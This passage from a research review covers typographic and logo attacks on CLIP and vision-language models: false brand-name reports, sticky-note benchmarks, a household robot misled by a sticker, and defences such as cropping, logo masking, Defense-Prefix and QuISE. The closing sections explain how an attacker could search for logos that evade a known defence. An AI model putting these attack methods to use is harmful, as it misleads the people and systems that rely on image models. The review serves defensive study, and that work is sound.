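The models answered "McDonald's" when shown the company's golden arches without any letters, and often described the word as visible. They did this even when instructed to extract only readable text. The logo's colour made little difference, and circular logos caused slightly more errors than irregular ones.

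Li and colleagues also report scores of 87% to 98% on Hard-60, a set of 60 difficult logos, but they describe the set in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the logos contain words in highly stylised lettering. In the appendix, they are symbol-only logos in which at least one model repeatedly reported text, yet most of the examples given there contain words, such as "Hot Wheels". The scores could measure either how well the models read or how well they avoid inventing text, so they are hard to use as evidence of either.

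The error rates of 53% to 66% on symbol-only logos don't measure how often a logo would change a model's description of the rest of the image. A model that reports the word "Nike" in a picture of a bare swoosh has recognised the logo and is wrong only about whether the name is printed there. It could make that error on a photograph of a dog wearing a swoosh and still describe the dog well. By contrast, a classifier that outputs "Boeing" because of a basketball emblem has misidentified the aircraft.

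The two errors could still be connected. When a model links a logo to a brand, its description may also reflect what the model associates with that brand. Li and colleagues discuss examples such as luxury for Louis Vuitton and athleticism for Nike, but they don't measure how often these associations distort a description.

### Switching off part of the projector

To find out where the false brand names come from, Li and colleagues averaged the projector's output vectors in LLaVA-1.6 for each symbol-only logo. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from this average, $\bar{z}$, whether the model would report nonexistent text:

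$$p(\text{false text}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar{z} + b)}}$$

The training favoured solutions in which most of the weights in $w$ were zero. Li and colleagues took the 32 dimensions with the largest weights and set them to zero in every image vector before it reached the language model. False reports of text fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on real text fell by 3.2 points. Setting 32 random dimensions to zero changed each result by less than 1 point.

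So a small part of the projector's output has a large effect on this error. But if the starting error rate was the 66% in the table, more than half of the errors remained. The experiment can't show that the association began in the projector, because CLIP could have learned it from captions that name the brands in their pictures, and setting the dimensions to zero would block it in either case. The intervention may also have weakened logo recognition in general, so it would be useful to know whether the altered model could still name the brand when asked.

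Other errors probably come from the language model. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to Adidas's three-stripe logo, and asked models to count. Five 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) counted perfectly on the originals but averaged only 6.1% accuracy on the altered logos. Two other 2025 models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, did similarly badly on the whole benchmark.

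For pictures of animals with an extra leg, a simple classifier could detect the change from the image encoders' output with 95.3% accuracy, but the five models' answers were right only 2.1% of the time. Evidently, the encoder can capture a change even when the model's answer is wrong, although Vo and colleagues report this check for legs and not for logos.

Adding the subject's name to the altered pictures, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered counting accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. "Adidas" isn't a possible answer to a question about the number of stripes, so this is a modest example of non-matching text misleading a generative model. The name probably biases the model further toward answering three, the usual number of stripes.

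### Larger language models resist written words better

Most of the evidence on written words concerns class-matching text. The average drop of 26 percentage points on *SCAM*'s 1,162 sticky-note photographs comes from 99 CLIP-type models, none of them generative. Westerhoff and colleagues tested a dozen generative models separately, asking each to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, presented in random order. The table shows most of the results, with LLaVA's encoder in the first row for comparison.

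| Model | Accuracy with a blank note | Accuracy with the misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, as a classifier | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (2024) | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B (2024) | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B (2024) | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 97.4% | 81.7% |
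| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (2024) | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |

When LLaVA's encoder was used as a classifier, it chose the written word about two times in three. The largest LLaVA model, built on the same encoder, chose the object 85% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore contain much of the information needed to recognise the object, as Rohin Shah argued about the apple, and a better language model can use that information.

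Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model with fewer than half as many parameters. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the notes better, but there was no clear gain in resistance, and overall performance fell.

Models that do well on handwritten notes can still be misled by more carefully chosen text. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini (2025) got 99.1% right on the *SCAM* photographs but only 54.8% on a collection for which a vision-language model had chosen misleading text to suit each picture. InternVL3.5 8B (2025) scored 78.7% and 4.5% on the same two collections.

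### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Lu and colleagues also replaced the misleading text in 600 pictures with neutral words such as "object", meaningless letters, or nothing at all. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) and LLaVA-OneVision 8B. Average accuracy rose from 57.1% with the misleading text to 86.6% with the replacements, close to the 88.9% for the original pictures. Changing only the text's appearance, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to just 64.6%. The mere presence of text therefore seems to matter much less for these models than for CLIP, where even made-up words changed many answers. The comparison with CLIP is rough because the pictures and tasks were different.

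Lu and colleagues ran a larger test, with 1,810 pairs of pictures and questions, and varied whether the added text was relevant to the question and whether it fitted the picture. Text irrelevant to the question had little effect, even when it described something visible. Unrelated pictures also seem to do little harm to large models. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added an unrelated picture to science questions, and GPT-4o (2024) lost only half a point.

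These results are reassuring about text that happens to be in a picture, but they don't show how artifacts found by search would affect the larger models. "Katsu" is relevant to a question about where a photograph was taken, even though it doesn't name a country. Lu and colleagues chose their irrelevant words to avoid such links. Random logos had little effect on CLIP either, but the search found others that misled it.

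Generative models have other spurious associations that a search could exploit. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of them from GPT-4o's errors on ordinary questions about images. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Choosing questions that GPT-4o got wrong makes low scores more likely, but the result suggests that other models share many of its associations.

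No published study appears to have tested misleading words or logos on a generative model released in 2026. Even *QuISE*, from August 2026, tested older and mostly small models. The trend in the *SCAM* results suggests that newer models would resist handwritten class names well, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a logo chosen for its effect on them.

### When a robot relies on CLIP directly

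Some larger systems act on CLIP's scores without a language model to check them against the rest of the picture. *Not What You Asked For* describes a simulated household robot that had to find an object and carry it to another place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name along the robot's route, so this test also used class-matching text. Of 1,199 tasks, they used the 59 in which the robot normally succeeded or failed only at the final placement.

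The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks, or 67.8%. It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife that was partly hiding the sticker in the other three. The researchers had added CLIP to the robot's original software and let it relabel an object as the goal whenever the similarity reached 0.28, so the failure rate applies to that design and not to household robots in general.

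Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the real objects and the stickers both scored only 0.28 to 0.30. The robot also stored CLIP's labels in a map of the room. In several tasks it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then came back to pick it up.

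## Which defences work when the misleading word or logo is not known in advance?

No published defence works reliably against every kind of artifact. Cropping the picture or masking its logos partly undoes the effect of misleading logos, even when the defender doesn't know which logos mislead. Describing the artifact in the prompt lowers attack success by up to 15%, but helps least with logos that contain no text. The defences with the largest measured gains switch off parts of the encoder or replace the text in the picture, but researchers have tested them only on text that spells out a wrong answer.

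### Why a list of class names is not enough

A defender who expects a typographic attack can run a text reader on each picture and reject any that contains a class name. This stops "senior" and, if the filter also checks within longer phrases, "Japan Cloud", but it misses "senors". Allowing differences of up to two letters would catch "senors" and "BING", but with "Boeing" on the list it would also flag ordinary words such as "being" and "going". The filter would still miss logos without text, "katsu" for "Japan", and "VODKA", which Qraitem and colleagues found for the class "woman".

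More than half of the images in LAION-2B contain text, so rejecting every image with text is impractical, even though it would solve the problem for misleading words. A practical defence has to weaken the effect of words and logos that nobody has identified in advance, while leaving the rest of the image usable.

### Averaging over ten crops

A logo usually covers a small part of the picture, so some crops of the picture won't contain it. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues used this with a technique from early image classifiers. They took five crops, one at each corner and one in the centre, and added a mirror image of each. With $z(x_i)$ for the scaled class scores of crop $x_i$, the classifier chooses the class with the highest average score:

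$$\bar{z}(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} z(x_i)$$

In the earlier example, "dog" led "iPod" by 3 on the clean photograph and trailed by 2 once someone had pasted the artifact. Suppose that a logo in the top left corner appears only in the top left crop and its mirror image, and that each crop otherwise scores like the whole picture. The average lead of "dog" is then

$$\frac{8 \times 3 + 2 \times (-2)}{10} = 2$$

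and the probability of "dog" is 88%, compared with 12% without cropping. With a logo in each of the four corners, eight of the ten crops contain one. The average lead becomes −1 and "iPod" wins with 73%.

The example slightly overstates how well the defence works, because a logo takes up a larger share of a crop than of the whole picture. A very strong logo can also defeat the defence when scores are averaged. If a logo shifted the scores by 20 instead of 5, the two affected crops would be enough to make "iPod" win. Averaging the ten crops' probabilities instead would prevent this, because two crops could then add at most 20% to the average probability of "iPod".

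How well cropping works also depends on where the logo is. AlexNet, one of those early classifiers, used ten crops, each 224 pixels wide, from a picture 256 pixels wide. A 25-pixel logo at the top centre appears whole in four of these crops and partly in two more, and a logo in the middle appears in all ten. *SLANT* pasted its logos only in the corners, where cropping works best. The later search by the same team found that logos were most effective at the top centre, so the *SLANT* results probably overstate how well cropping would work against an attacker who can choose where to put the logo.

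### Masking the logos

The other defence in *SLANT* puts a black mask over anything it detects as a logo before the picture reaches the classifier. It detects logos with OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which finds things in a picture from a text description and so doesn't need a list of particular logos.

Each method did better on a different task:

- On hateful memes, masking recovered more. With the logos pasted on, the accuracy of two of the three detectors had fallen close to the 50% of random guessing, and they flagged almost none of the hateful memes. Cropping made the detectors miss more hateful memes even when there was no logo, because a meme's meaning often depends on text and images from different parts of the picture.
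- On ImageNet, cropping was generally better. The object usually takes up only part of the photograph, so a crop can lose a corner and still show it.
- On faces, the two were about equal on average, but cropping worked much better for "selfish" and masking for "arrogant". When the researchers tested the generative model LLaVA, cropping was more effective.

The explanation for ImageNet shows why cropping does little harm there, but not why masking does worse. One possible reason is that the detector misses some logos, which then keep their full effect, while cropping weakens every corner logo, detected or not. Some of the logos found for "traffic light" are little more than patches of colour, which a detector could easily overlook.

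Given the results for single adjectives, a defender would have to try both methods on each task. In some cases, even the better method left performance well below normal. Masking can also remove useful evidence, such as an airline's emblem on a tail fin.

### Describing the artifact in the prompt

A third approach changes the text prompts instead of the picture. Soon after OpenAI published its example of an apple labelled "iPod", Gwern Branwen, a reader of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, pointed to demonstrations in which fuller prompts greatly reduced such errors. A description that mentions both an apple and a piece of paper labelled "iPod" fits the picture better than "iPod" alone.

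The people who wrote those prompts already knew what was on the paper and what was behind it. A defender knows neither, so has to add the same detail to every class description. Later work did this for text, with prompts such as "a photo of a dog with cat written on it", and Qraitem and colleagues extended the method to logos in 2025. In their version, a text reader extracts any words, a detector finds logos and other symbols, and another model describes them. The description then goes into the prompt. One description in their supplement is "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol", which avoids mentioning danger.

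The defender of a CLIP classifier therefore has to detect the artifact first, without knowing whether it is misleading. LLaVA needs no separate detector because it is prompted to describe any text or graphics, but it will leave out any artifact it overlooks.

These prompts lowered attack success by up to 15% compared with ordinary prompts. It is unclear whether this is a drop in percentage points or a relative drop. With the full reduction, an attack that had succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 65% of the time if the figure means percentage points, or 68% if it is relative. Text remained the most effective artifact. Attack success fell markedly for logos with letters and least for symbol-only logos.

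A simplified calculation suggests why symbols are harder. Let $u$ be the embedding of the clean picture, $t$ the change caused by the artifact, and $w_c$ and $w_{c^*}$ the embeddings of the correct and target descriptions. Suppose that the extra detail changes these by $e_c$ and $e_{c^*}$. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, the target's lead is

$$(u+t)\cdot(w_{c^*} - w_c) \;+\; (u+t)\cdot(e_{c^*} - e_c)$$

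If the detail changes both descriptions in the same way, the second term is zero and the prompt has no effect. The prompt helps only when the detail improves the fit of the correct description more than that of the target. This is likely when the detail is a written class name. Adding "with iPod written on it" to "a photo of an iPod" gives little new information, while adding it to "a photo of a dog" describes part of the picture that the description had left out. Mentioning a yellow sign adds equally new information to both descriptions, so most of its effect should cancel. If this is right, the prompts should work well for "senors", which nearly repeats "senior", and less well for "katsu".

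Simply mentioning that there is writing doesn't seem to be enough, since it didn't help against non-matching words when Lemesle and colleagues tried it.

In 2026, Lu and colleagues retested artifact-aware prompting on four generative models, with misleading text only. It corrected 19% to 29% of the answers that the text had turned from right to wrong, but introduced errors in 2% to 13% of the answers that had stayed right despite the text. For GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the four, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.9%.

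### A learned prefix before the class name

An older defence also changes only the text, but learns the change. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained a single vector that acts as an extra word before the class name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog". Both encoders stay fixed. The training pictures came from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a wrong class name written on them, and the loss was

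$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term is low when the classifier labels the altered pictures correctly using the descriptions with the prefix. The second is low when the prefix leaves the classifier's probabilities on clean pictures unchanged. Without the second term, average accuracy on clean pictures was 55.4% instead of 60.9%.

The comparison below uses a small CLIP model. The results for clean pictures and for pictures containing wrong class names are averages over ten datasets, and the last column is an average over three sets of photographs with physical labels. PAINT, another defence, trains the image encoder on altered pictures, then mixes the new weights with the original ones.

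| Method | Clean pictures | Wrong class name added by a program | Photographs with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Matrix that removes spelling | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Because the prefix changes only the class descriptions, an operator who has already computed the embeddings of millions of pictures can keep them. Azuma and Matsui also used the same prefix, without further training, in a CLIP-based object detector. On one collection with misleading text in each object's box, the detector's score rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when it was given the correct boxes, but only from 11.0 to 14.4 when it had to find them.

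The method has done less well in larger models. Liu and colleagues retested it in 2026 on the photographs with handwritten labels that Materzyńska and colleagues collected. It raised accuracy from 46.2% to 84.4% on ViT-B/16, but only from 42.5% to 50.0% on ViT-bigG, the largest model. Their own method of switching off heads reached 83.1% on ViT-bigG.

Azuma and Matsui trained and tested the prefix only on class names. It may help with misspellings if the encoder represents them much like the correct word. It seems less likely to help with symbol-only logos. The prefix changes the text embedding to distinguish a picture of a mouse from a picture of the word "mouse", while keeping the meaning of "mouse". An emblem that the encoder represents like a traffic light would therefore still match the description of a traffic light.

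### Replacing the text before the model answers

*QuISE*, the 2026 method from Lu and colleagues, edits the picture. It is for generative models and needs no access to their internals:

1. The model reads the text in the picture, and a separate program locates it.
2. The model picks out any text that could influence its answer to the question.
3. An editing program replaces that text with a word that has nothing to do with the question or the picture, and makes a second version with a different word.
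4. The model answers the question for both versions. If the answers agree, that answer stands. Otherwise the answer for the original picture stands.

The second version protects accuracy on questions that require reading. If someone asks for the name on a street sign, the two edited signs show different names, so the method uses the original. With one edited picture, Qwen2.5-VL 7B kept 40% of its normal score on questions about text in clean pictures; with two, it kept 80%. Requiring agreement among three raised this to 83% but corrected slightly fewer of the errors caused by misleading text.

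The method corrected 68% to 75% of those errors across four models and introduced errors in about 1% or less of the answers that had stayed right. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on 8,558 altered pictures rose from 46.8% to 78.0%. On three ordinary recognition tasks with clean pictures, the method changed none of 9,006 answers from right to wrong. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it raised accuracy under attack by a further 0.9 to 2.5 points, but damaged the models' ability to read far more.

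*QuISE* doesn't need a list of forbidden words, so it could in principle stop "katsu". The model would have to flag the word as something that might influence its answer about the country, which seems likely. It is much less likely to flag "VS" in a question about hair colour. The second step works only if the model can predict which words affect it, and accidental associations are the hardest to predict. The method doesn't stop symbol-only logos, because it leaves pictures without text unchanged.

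Lu and colleagues tested text that misled the models about the question, not artifacts found by search. Their reported recovery is higher than that of Defense-Prefix (39%) or switching off attention heads (58%), but those two percentages come from CLIP classifiers, so we can't tell which defence would work best on the same model.

### Filtering the training data

The defences described so far deal with a model that has already learned the association. Changing the training data could prevent the model from learning it. *T-MARS*, a filter from Maini and colleagues, aims to remove images whose only link to the caption is the text they contain. It hides the text in each image, scores how well the image and caption match, and drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. An earlier filter had to read the text to find captions that repeat it, whereas T-MARS only has to locate the text, which takes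 about a tenth of the computation.

The filter improved ordinary accuracy, and the gain grew with the amount of data. Compared with training on unfiltered LAION pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.6 points with 16 million pairs, 4.8 with 32 million and 6.1 with 64 million. On a pool of 128 million pairs from the DataComp benchmark, accuracy was 33.0% with the filter and 27.3% with selection by CLIP score. *T-MARS* does not measure accuracy under attack.

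A hand count of the sample of 500 pairs suggests that the filter would give partial protection. It removed 95 of the 103 images where only the text matched the caption, but kept 46 of the 96 where both the text and the objects did. Matching text therefore remained in 54 of the 250 images kept, or 22%, down from 40% in the full sample, so training would still reward reading, though less often. The filter is designed to keep images where both match, because they are good for recognising objects. Apple's experiment, which removed nearly all the sensitivity to written class names, discarded every image in which the team detected text.

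*Devil in the Number* (2023) followed with another text-masking filter, and Lin and colleagues trained their model on about 100 million pairs whose images contain no text. DataComp's own filter made little difference to attacks with artifacts found by search. None of these filters targets symbol-only logos. A filter could mask logos as well as text before scoring, which would remove pairs whose image and caption are linked only by a brand. Qraitem and colleagues instead suggest writing captions that say how a logo relates to the rest of the picture. Nobody appears to have trained a model either way and then tried to mislead it with logos.

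### How the defences compare

The last three columns of the table show whether anyone has tested the defence on each kind of artifact. *SLANT* didn't separate logos with letters from those without, so "mixed" means the test logos included both kinds.

| Defence | What it must find or know | Cost on clean pictures | Cost in reading | Non-matching text | Logos with text | Symbol-only logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
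| Ten-crop averaging | Nothing | Misses more hateful memes | Can cut text off | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Logo masking | Where the logos are | Can hide useful logos | Can hide brand names | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Artifact-aware prompts | The artifact, and a description of it | No figure for CLIP | Text stays in the picture | Yes | Yes | Yes, helps least |
| Defense-Prefix | Class names, during training | 0.6 points | Image encoder unchanged | No | No | No |
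| Switching off heads | Which heads carry text | 0.2 to 1.0 points | Large in a small model | No | No | No |
| *QuISE* | Text that could affect the answer | None on three tasks | About 20% in one model | No | No | No |
| *T-MARS* | Where the text is in training images | Accuracy rises | Not measured directly | No | No | No |
| Training without any text | Where the text is in training images | Accuracy rises | Worse at reading tasks | No | No | No |

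The evidence on logos covers only the first three rows. An operator who can't retrain the model and worries mainly about logos in the corners of ordinary photographs could reasonably choose cropping, which doesn't need a detector. Masking is better for memes, documents and other images whose meaning is spread across the picture.

### When the attacker knows the defence

None of these defences appears to have been tested against an attacker who knew about it and chose artifacts to get around it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect that changing the wording or font wouldn't help an attacker, because the heads they switch off respond to writing in general, but they name heavily warped text, very low-contrast text and handwriting as plausible ways around the defence. The inclusion of handwriting is surprising, since their method did well on photographs of handwritten labels.

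Such a test would be easy to run for artifacts found by search, because the search needs only the classifier's answers and an attacker can run it on the whole defended system. Scoring 87,000 candidates on ten pictures takes 870,000 classifications, and ten-crop averaging raises that to 8.7 million, which is still feasible. The search would tend to return logos that the detector misses if the defence is masking, or symbols whose descriptions don't help if it is artifact-aware prompts. A defence that halves the success of logos chosen for the undefended model could therefore do much less against logos chosen for the defended one.

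Defenders can use *SPELUNKA* (2026) to search for associations that nobody thought to test. One model writes captions for a set of images, and another extracts every item named in the captions, such as "smartphone" or "brick wall", and groups words with the same meaning. The method then looks for spurious correlations between these items and a target description. It can find an unexpected cue without a prior list, but only if the cue appears in both the defender's images and their captions. A caption may well omit a small emblem in a corner.

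Running the logo search on one's own model would cover those emblems if they are in the collection. But blocking the logos it finds helps only if few other logos can mislead the model. If 1% of the 87,000 logos can, a defender who blocks the 50 most effective ones leaves the attacker about 820.
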